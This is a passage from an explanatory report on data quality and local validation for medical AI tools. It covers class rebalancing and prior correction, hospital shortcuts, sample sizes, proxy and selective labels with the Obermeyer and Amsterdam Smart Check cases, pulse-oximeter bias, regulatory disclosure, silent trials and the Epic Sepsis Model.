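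Imaging differences usually separated the groups more than demographic differences did. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or view raised average subgroup accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Extra training scans should therefore help with a difference like the clinic's unusual machine. However, the distance can be misleading for very small groups, because estimates from few cases tend to be too high.

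Studies that only compare existing groups give conflicting results on whether models do worse on groups with fewer training images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports worse results for the age groups with fewer images. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), models that write chest X-ray reports almost always did best on Black patients, who had less than half as many images as White patients. Such comparisons can't separate the effect of fewer examples from that of harder cases, so experiments that vary the mix of groups in the training data are better evidence.

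### Oversampling and the correction it requires

Developers who can't collect more diseased cases often rebalance the data they have. Random oversampling duplicates diseased cases, undersampling discards healthy ones, and SMOTE creates artificial diseased cases by interpolating between similar real ones. Developers usually continue until the two groups are equal in size. A model trained on data in which half the patients are ill then produces risk scores that are much too high for a population in which 1% are.

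Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. The odds of disease for a given scan are the odds in the population multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the image, and resampling changes only the population odds. These are 1 to 1 in the balanced training data but 1 to 99 in screening, so the developer has to divide the model's odds by 99. In log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p)), this is a subtraction:

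$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{true}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{model}}) - \left[\operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{train}}) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{pop}})\right].$$

With a prevalence π of 50% in training and 1% in the population, the bracket equals ln 99, or about 4.6. *Rare Events* calls this the prior correction and credits it to the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng, who studied outcomes such as wars in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). It has a large effect on the screening tool's scores:

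| Model's score | Model's odds | Corrected odds | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.09 | 8.3% |
| 95.2% | 19.8 | 0.20 | 16.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 50% |

A hospital that counts a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm should flag scans with a true probability above 1/6, which corresponds to a raw score of 95.2%. If it applied the 1/6 threshold to the raw scores, it would flag every scan with a true probability above 0.2%.

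The derivation in *MMIL* (2024) states the main assumption, which is that a case's chance of entering the training set can depend only on its label. Adding cancers from patients with symptoms would break that assumption, since their tumours tend to be larger. The formula can also be inaccurate for some types of model. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), two random forests (models that combine many decision trees) had similar scores before the correction, but their corrected predictions differed by 4.9% on average. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead uses local cases with known outcomes, choosing the shift that makes their average score equal the observed prevalence.

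*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports errors of about the size the formula predicts in a study of ovarian tumours. Cancer was present in 19% of the training cases, so balancing them should raise the log-odds by about 1.4. The balanced models' scores were too high by 1.3 to 1.5. At a threshold of 50%, balancing raised sensitivity from about 30% to about 70%, but lowering the threshold on the original model had the same effect.

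Resampling also does not usually help a model rank patients. The standard measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They found no general gain in AUC from any of the three methods, and calibration usually got worse. The only clear gain in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91, came from undersampling a dataset of 3.7 million blood-sugar readings, but undersampling also made the probabilities much less accurate. The datasets were tables of measurements, so the results may not fully apply to networks that analyze images.

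These findings support training on all available data and adjusting the threshold afterwards, but they don't rule out collecting data unevenly when labels are expensive. Once a training set contains many healthy scans, adding more helps little, so a developer can label every cancer and a random fraction of the healthy scans, then correct the scores for the uneven sampling.

### When another hospital's data make the model worse

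Scans from other hospitals are new cases rather than copies, but adding them can still lower accuracy. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on chest X-rays from four hospital datasets to recognise nine labels. They compared models trained on one hospital's data with models trained on data from that hospital and a second one, and tested both on patients from the two hospitals. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy in the worst-performing of four groups (diseased and healthy patients at each hospital).

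The likely cause is that models use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease. If 20% of one hospital's patients have a disease and 5% of another's do, recognising the hospital helps to predict the disease in the pooled data. Networks do this easily: one identified which of the four hospitals had made an X-ray 73% of the time from a central patch of eight by eight pixels. A model that relies on this clue raises too many false alarms at the first hospital and misses too much disease at the second. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose where the shortcut gives the right answer and fell where it gives the wrong one.

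Compton and colleagues then removed healthy X-rays until both hospitals had the same disease rate. This improved 45 of the 47 pooled models, but only 33 of them beat the model trained on one hospital. Some of the original declines may have come from the fixed cut-off, since adding a source with little disease lowers the scores. A new cut-off might have recovered part of the loss.

Adding cases can make a model worse if they all come from an outside source and belong to one class. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on a Canadian breast screening programme, whose AUC fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644 when abnormal cases from two public collections were added to its training data. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity dropped from 66% to between 53% and 55%, with almost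 no change in specificity. Changing the threshold can't reverse the fall in AUC. Every outside image in training was abnormal, so the model could classify it by recognising its source. The team retrained only the last part of the network, and full retraining might have given a different result. Still, a developer who adds cancers from a public collection to a screening dataset creates the same shortcut. Removing a source that contains only one class can also improve a model. Rolf and colleagues raised the AUC of a skin lesion model from 0.890 to 0.905 by removing its largest source, which contained only benign images.

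Similarity between hospitals is a rough guide to which data to add. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals and measured similarity by training a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The classifier's score significantly predicted which hospitals' data would transfer well, though with a correlation of only −0.30, while differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not.

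A developer who has no labelled cases from the target hospital can't tell which single source would work best there, but combining sources at least avoids relying only on the worst one. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), models trained on two sources had an AUC on a third that was 0.034 higher than for the worse single source but 0.048 lower than for the better one, so combining them brought no overall gain. But in *OSF* (2026), a study of sleep recordings, pre-training (a general first stage of learning) on several sources helped on every task in an outside dataset. When pre-training uses no diagnoses, as is often the case, the model can't learn to associate a source with a disease at that stage.

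For the screening tool, an outside hospital should supply healthy scans as well as cancers. The developer should then train one model with the added data and one without it, and compare the two on scans from the programme's own five sites.

### How many diseased patients a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of diseased patients in the test, regardless of how many healthy scans are included. If the tool detects 18 of the 20 cancers the clinic sees in a year, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The tool could be missing almost a third of the clinic's cancers or almost none. A result of 12 out of 20 would give an interval of 36% to 81%, which excludes 90%. One year's cancers may therefore be enough to reject the tool for the clinic, but they are too few to show that it works well there.

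To estimate a sensitivity s within a margin m, the developer needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times s(1-s)}{m^2}$$

diseased patients. For a margin of five percentage points around 90%, this comes to 139 patients, or about seven years of the clinic's cancers. Halving the margin would quadruple the number and take 28 years. The programme as a whole has 500 cancers a year, enough for a margin of 2.6 points. Specificity is much easier to measure, since the clinic's 1,980 healthy scans a year give a margin of about one point. All these figures assume a random sample in which each patient counts once.

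Seven years is too long to wait, and the alternatives all rest on further assumptions:

| Remedy | Effect in the running example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pool similar clinics | Seven clinics supply 140 cancers in a year | The tool works equally well at all of them |
| Use archived scans | Seven past years supply 140 cancers | The machine, its settings and the patients have not changed |
| Enrich the test set with cancers | About 600 scans replace 13,900 | The hospital can find its cancers without the tool, and the selected scans are typical |
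| Generate synthetic cases | Any number of images | The generator reproduces how cancers look on the clinic's machine |

Pooling results across clinics can hide the failure the test is meant to find. If the tool detects 19 of 20 cancers at each of six clinics but only 12 of 20 at a seventh, the pooled sensitivity is 126 out of 140, or 90%. The developer should check how much the clinics differ before relying on the combined figure.

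Enriching a sample with cancers reduces the number of healthy scans a hospital has to collect, but not the number of cancers. A hospital with 139 cancers needs only about 457 healthy scans to estimate a specificity of 95% to within two percentage points. Because cancers are overrepresented in this sample, the hospital then has to recalculate the share of flagged patients who have cancer, using the real prevalence of 1%.

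Synthetic cases are the weakest evidence for a test. A thousand images generated from 20 patients still reflect only 20 patients' cancers, so an interval calculated from all thousand would be much too narrow. Andersen and colleagues warn that SMOTE can create physically impossible combinations of values in tables of clinical data. Synthetic cases can also leak information from the test set into training. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* describes a simulation with random data, on which no model should achieve an AUC above about 0.5. The models behaved as expected when the researchers applied SMOTE correctly, but appeared to perform far better when they applied it before separating training from test data. Synthetic cases are more defensible for finding faults, for example by adding the clinic machine's typical noise to real scans with known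 cancers. A miss on such a scan is a useful warning, but a detection is little evidence of how the model will perform on the clinic's real patients.

If none of these options is good enough, the hospital can leave the clinic out of the conditions of use until it has collected more cancer cases.

### Sample-size guidance for clinical prediction models

Medical statisticians have worked out sample sizes in most detail for models that estimate a patient's risk from a list of measurements. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended testing an existing model on new patients who include at least 100 with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, later found simulation-based calculations more reliable than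 rules of thumb. Riley and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise tailoring the calculation to the model and setting, so that the study estimates calibration, discrimination and clinical usefulness precisely.

Calibration can require far more patients than the old rule when the outcome is rare. One measure is the ratio of observed to predicted cases, which should be close to 1. For a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.1, the required number of patients is

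$$N = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi \times 0.051^2},$$

where π is the prevalence and 0.051 is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of surgery for ovarian cancer, uses Riley's methods to plan a new risk model and arrives at 18,839 patients for an outcome that affects 2% of them. At the screening programme's prevalence of 1%, the formula gives about 38,000 scans, including 380 cancers. The whole programme collects that many in nine months, but the clinic alone would need 19 years. As *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* points out, the model's complexity is irrelevant here, because the model is already fixed.

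Model complexity affects how many cases are needed for development. Riley's framework aims to limit overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns and makes predictions that are too extreme. For 25 predictor parameters and an outcome that occurs in 2% of patients, *P-POSSUM Falls Short* calculates a minimum of 8,430 patients if the expected AUC is 0.8 and 21,720 if it is 0.7. The lower AUC requires more patients because weaker predictors are harder to distinguish from chance.

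A developer has only one dataset, which may miss such a target even if datasets of that size meet it on average. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examines the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme. In one example, 300 patients were enough for an average slope of 0.9, but the slope varied widely from sample to sample. The paper proposes a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. For models with fewer than about ten predictors, this requires substantially more patients than meeting the target on average. Riley and colleagues have also addressed the precision and fairness of risk estimates for individual patients, in papers cited by *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026).

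The development formulas are based on the number of predictors, so they suit a risk score with 25 inputs better than an image network with millions of parameters. The developer of the screening tool can instead train on increasing fractions of the data, plot the loss for each site and extend the curves to larger datasets. The pilots with book reviews are a reason to extend the curves only a short way and to repeat the process as new scans arrive.

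## Checking the data for wrong labels and hidden gaps

A dataset can contain every site, machine and age group in the right proportion and still produce a bad model, because the labels may be wrong or the model may rely on the wrong features of an image. An ordinary test often misses these faults, because the test cases come from the same records as the training cases and share their mistakes. Article 10 of the AI Act requires a search for biases but doesn't prescribe a method. Most useful checks need information from outside the dataset.

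### Labels that stand in for something else

Developers often lack data on the quantity they care about, so they train on a substitute that is easier to record, called a proxy label. A proxy does harm when its relation to the real quantity differs between groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs.

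The researchers compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical histories. Among patients the algorithm classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The researchers then simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to the American health policy foundation NIHCM. This raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

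Testing the algorithm against recorded costs would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs reasonably well. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have solved the problem either, since their recorded costs would also have been too low. The bias shrank when the researchers changed the target, for example to a direct measure of health.

To check for a bad proxy, a developer has to take an independent measure of what matters and compare it across groups of patients with similar scores. Suppose the label for the lung screening tool is "biopsy confirmed cancer within a year", and a quarter of the small clinic's cancer patients live too far away to have a biopsy in time. Five of the clinic's 20 cancers then enter the data as healthy scans. A cancer registry would eventually show that clinic patients with a score of 10% have cancer more often than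 hospital patients with the same score.

### Outcomes known only for selected people

In other datasets, the label measures the right thing, but only for people selected by an earlier decision. Researchers call these selective labels. Suppose the screening programme records a cancer only if a radiologist flagged the scan, and radiologists catch 450 of the year's 500 cancers. The other 50 patients are recorded as healthy. A tool that flags the same 450 patients then appears to have a sensitivity of 100%. A better tool that also finds 30 of the missed cancers appears to have the same sensitivity, and those 30 cancers are counted as false alarms.

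Amsterdam had a version of this problem with Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for staff to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with real errors. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

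Those 3,400 cases were not typical of applicants. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's cooperation, notes that more than half of them carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The label also depended on investigators' judgement. If they had been quicker to find fault with one group, the model could have learned to do the same.

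The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Whether the model looked biased, and against whom, depended on the measure, as figures from Lighthouse Reports for the original model show:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
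| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who gave no reason for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the last. Because the share of applications that deserved investigation differed between the groups, no adjustment to an imperfect model could equalise all these measures at once. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation burdens the applicant.

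The data scientists reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among applications that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at nearly equal rates. But the gap between parents and people without children grew, and the city had not examined that gap.

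The result did not hold in live use. In a pilot in mid-2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at picking the applications that deserved one. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found such bias very difficult to justify. The city went back to its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

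Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would have prevented the excess investigations. A low threshold would be expected with so many positive cases in the training data, but it doesn't obviously explain the reversal. Selective labels may also have affected the fairness test. Experts had re-investigated the applications that the original model flagged, so the city may not have known the right answer for people flagged only by the reweighted model.

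Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 146 women and 120 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

Evaluators can check for selective labels by finding out the correct label for a random sample of the people who were not selected. Amsterdam, for example, could have extended its consequence-free re-investigations to some unflagged applications. A rare disease requires a much larger sample. If the screening tool clears 47,075 scans a year and 50 of them show missed cancers, a random sample of 1,000 cleared scans will contain about one. Following up every patient through a cancer registry finds more, but takes years.

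### Easy and hard cases under one label

A label such as "lung cancer" covers both large solid tumours and faint ones that even specialists overlook. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named such unrecognised subclasses "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. If most cases under a label are easy, a model can score well while failing on the hard ones.

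One example was a model that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. When a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, the model's detection rate was only 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% for the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone.

Wrong labels can also cluster in a subclass. In a public collection of bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a radiologist's review found that only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". The researchers trained a model on those labels, and its AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative disease. They doubt that this weakness matters clinically, since the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

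In a more dangerous case, a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, had an AUC of 0.87 on a public set of chest X-rays. A radiologist who looked through its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the team separated the images, the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Four-fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model was worst at finding collapsed lungs in untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

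Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to look for hidden subclasses:

| Check | Result in their study | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts list the subclasses in advance and label them in the test set | Found the weakness on subtle hip fractures | Misses any subclass that nobody thought to list |
| An expert reviews the model's errors and looks for patterns | Found the chest drains | Depends on the reviewer's eye, and rare subclasses may not form a visible pattern |
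| A program clusters cases by the model's internal representation and compares error rates | Drains appeared in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one | Gave no useful separation on the bone X-rays |

The tables of age, sex and ethnicity that developers usually compile would not have revealed the drains. More generally, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the variables available to developers often don't match the groups on which a model does badly. Clustering can also miss such groups, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Training encourages a network to disregard irrelevant variation in its inputs, such as small differences in how a machine made the image. Cases that differ only in this way may not form a separate cluster, even if the difference causes errors.

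For the screening tool, a sensible start would be to have radiologists sort the test set's cancers by size, density and position, then review all the misses. This is manageable because the tool misses only about 50 of a year's 500 cancers.

### Cues tied to the hospital or the scanner

The model for collapsed lungs had probably learned to recognise chest drains as well as the condition. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the disease but isn't part of it. The hospital was the shortcut in the experiments where a second hospital's X-rays lowered accuracy, and the scanner can also be one if sicker patients tend to be scanned on a particular machine.

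A shortcut can make a model look moderately good even if it can't detect the disease. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of scans from two hospitals, with a disease rate of 20% at one and 5% at the other. A model that recognises only the hospital, and scores every scan from the first higher than any from the second, has an AUC of 0.67 on the combined data. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

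Developers should therefore calculate results for each hospital and each type of scanner before combining them. This won't reveal reliance on a cue that varies within a hospital, such as a chest drain. To detect that, developers have to collect cases where only the cue or only the disease is present, which here means collapsed lungs without a drain and drains in patients whose lungs have re-expanded. Testing at a hospital that contributed no training data also helps, though its machines and practices may produce the same cue.

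A product's false alarm rate can differ a good deal between makes of scanner even when its sensitivity doesn't. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the figures for a product approved in Japan that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans. Its sensitivity was between 65% and 69% on all four makes, but false alarms per patient ranged from 1.3 on Canon machines to 2.9 on Siemens machines. The figures don't show the cause, which could be a shortcut, a difference in image processing or a different mix of patients. A hospital switching to another make of scanner would still want to know about the gap in false alarms.

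### Measurements that err more for some groups

Sometimes errors in the data come from the measuring instrument. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high in people with darker skin, so staff may miss a dangerous fall in oxygen. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* cites 2020 research in which Black patients were three times as likely as White patients to have low oxygen that the oximeter failed to show. The consumer group Public Citizen cites a 2023 study of more than 24,000 hospital stays for COVID-19 that found a smaller difference, with hidden low oxygen in nearly 20% of Black or Hispanic patients and 13% of White patients.

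This error can enter an AI system through its inputs or its labels, and more data helps only in the first case. Suppose a hospital alert system uses oximeter readings as inputs but learns from labels based on blood tests. With enough dark-skinned patients in the data, and some way to tell them apart, it could learn that a reading of 93% is more worrying for them than for other patients. If the labels also come from the oximeter, the model will learn the error however many patients the developer adds. Testing the model against those labels will not reveal the error either, because the labels contain it too.

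Sleep apnea grades are labels of this sort. Doctors grade sleep apnea by counting how often a patient's breathing stops or becomes shallow, and some scoring rules count an event only if the oximeter also records a drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that such scoring identified about 20% fewer of the events visible in the airflow in Black participants than in White participants. If that reduction applied to a patient with 18 events an hour, the recorded count would be about 14, below the usual cut-off of 15 for moderate disease. A model trained on these grades would learn to classify that patient's apnea as mild.

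The remedy is to compare the instrument with a more accurate one, separately for each group. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* describes such a comparison in 24 English intensive care units. Researchers took 11,018 paired readings from 903 patients, one by oximeter and one from arterial blood, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of relying on recorded ethnicity. A developer can use a smaller sample. If the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of three percentage points, one pair from each of 200 patients in a group is enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.4 points.

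Manufacturers have been slow to publish such evidence. A review described in the trade magazine Sleep Review found that only 25% of the FDA's oximeter clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the agency issued guidance on the subject. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's newer draft guidance recommends testing each oximeter on at least 150 people across three skin-tone groups.

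### What approved devices disclose about their data

A hospital that buys a device can seldom run these checks on the developer's data, so it depends on what the developer publishes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 4.5% of the summaries described the demographic make-up of the people studied, and 8.7% gave results by subgroup. The share giving subgroup results was 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% for later ones.

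Later reviews also found some improvement from a low base. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% of summaries reported patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 1,227 summaries. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose over the years from 20% to over 50%, while the share with prospective tests, which follow new patients instead of using archived cases, stayed at around 10%.

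*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of summaries with evidence on fairness, such as subgroup results, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The rise can look larger than it is because these percentages exclude 586 of the 1,105 summaries for containing no relevant evidence. Across all the summaries from all five years, the share is about 12%.

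Published studies often leave out results for different groups of patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies of commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients in each sex, age or ethnic group, but only 77 also gave results for those groups. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to include subgroup results. In Japan, Kikuchi and colleagues found that none of the package inserts for 20 radiology products gave the age, sex and ethnicity of the patients tested, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

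Simple arithmetic shows how little an overall figure guarantees. If a tool's overall sensitivity is S and a subgroup accounts for a share x of the diseased patients, the worst case is that every miss falls in that subgroup, whose sensitivity is then

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}.$$

Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. With that average, sensitivity could be as low as 66% for women, who made up 47% of the patients, and zero for a group that makes up 14%. The lung screening tool could likewise miss all 20 of the small clinic's cancers and still reach 90% overall. Such extremes are unlikely, but the overall figure doesn't rule them out.

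Salih and colleagues acknowledge that missing information in a public summary doesn't prove that the developer skipped the analysis. A hospital can ask the developer for subgroup results before it buys, and can do more testing of its own if the developer refuses.

### Whether better representation closes the gaps

In the experiments on the mix of training data, extra cases from a group helped mainly when that group's images looked different to the model. The labels were assumed to be correct, so the results don't apply where labels are wrong for one group, as with health costs or oximeter readings.

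A gap closed in one dataset may remain in another. Smart Check's reweighting worked on one set of applications and failed on the next. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found a similar problem across hospitals in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). Correcting models that used demographic features as shortcuts closed the gaps on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest in new settings. A developer who picks the model with the smallest gap on the original data may therefore pick the wrong one for use elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to do better in the new settings.

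Many researchers still regard data collection as the main remedy. Almarie and colleagues call poor representation a systemic flaw and cite a review in which nine of 11 studies of AI in cardiology found significant differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups. The review suggests that such differences are common, but it doesn't show that under-representation caused them. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* argues for building datasets in poorer countries, citing a review of 110 collections of MRI scans that found none from low- and middle-income countries. The argument is hard to rebut for patients there, because without any of their scans a developer can neither train a tool for them nor find out how well it works for them.

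Supporters of data collection can also reply that the failures above are poor evidence against it. Amsterdam reweighted old investigations, which added no information about people nobody had investigated. Obermeyer and colleagues needed records of patients' actual health to discover the bias in the cost label, and building a better target requires such records too. A radiologist discovered the chest drains only by looking at the images again.

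These replies are convincing if "data collection" includes better labels, reference measurements and outcomes for people whom earlier decisions passed over, but much weaker if it means more records from the same source. Seven years of the clinic's scans will contain 140 cancers. If a quarter of them are mislabeled, 35 will be recorded as healthy, and collecting for another seven years will double both numbers.

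## Testing the system where it will be used before relying on it

A hospital can test an AI tool it buys on its own patients, even though it can rarely fix the tool's development data. External validation means testing a system on data from sites not involved in its development, and local validation means testing it at the site that plans to use it. In the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA says that test data should generally come from sites other than the development sites, and that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Good results at three sites are encouraging for a fourth hospital, but it can't infer from them which threshold to use or how many alerts to expect.

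### From archived cases to full use

A cautious hospital starts with archived cases, moves on to live cases with the output hidden, then shows the output to a few users and finally to everyone. For the lung screening tool, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that should stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on past scans with known outcomes | Poor accuracy on local patients or machines | Faults in the live data feed; changes since the scans were made | Accuracy below the agreed minimum, overall or in a subgroup |
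| Silent trial on new scans | Missing inputs, an outdated threshold, the number of scans flagged | How radiologists react; whether patients benefit | More flagged scans than clinics can handle, or accuracy well below the retrospective result |
| Limited release to a few radiologists | Over-reliance, ignored warnings, delays | Rare harms; problems at other sites | Radiologists miss more cancers with the tool than without it |
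| Full use | Rare failures and slow changes | What would have happened without the tool, unless some scans bypass it | Harm, misses or workload above a limit set in advance |

A silent trial can expose failures that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The team ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions, so no infant's treatment depended on them. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The team found that the infants' ages, which kidney was blocked and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial data.

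Some results of a silent trial arrive much sooner than others. A hospital can count flagged scans from the first day, which is how the British mammography team discovered its outdated threshold within about two weeks. A missed case of sepsis usually becomes apparent during the same hospital stay, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team that ran a chest X-ray system with its output hidden also used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

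Hospitals have little guidance on how to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how teams conduct these trials and what they measure. A supplier's statement that its product passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the supplier also says how long the trial ran, what it measured and what counted as passing.

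### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how far a tool's accuracy at a hospital can fall short of the developer's figures. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a patient's risk score for sepsis from their records. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

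Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it would have raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and still missed 1,709 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

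Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such labels by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

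Epic disputed the findings, as Kat Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients clinicians might otherwise have missed.

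The argument about the threshold is weak. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The model could have helped the 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of them. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, and it also supports testing the model locally before switching on the alerts.

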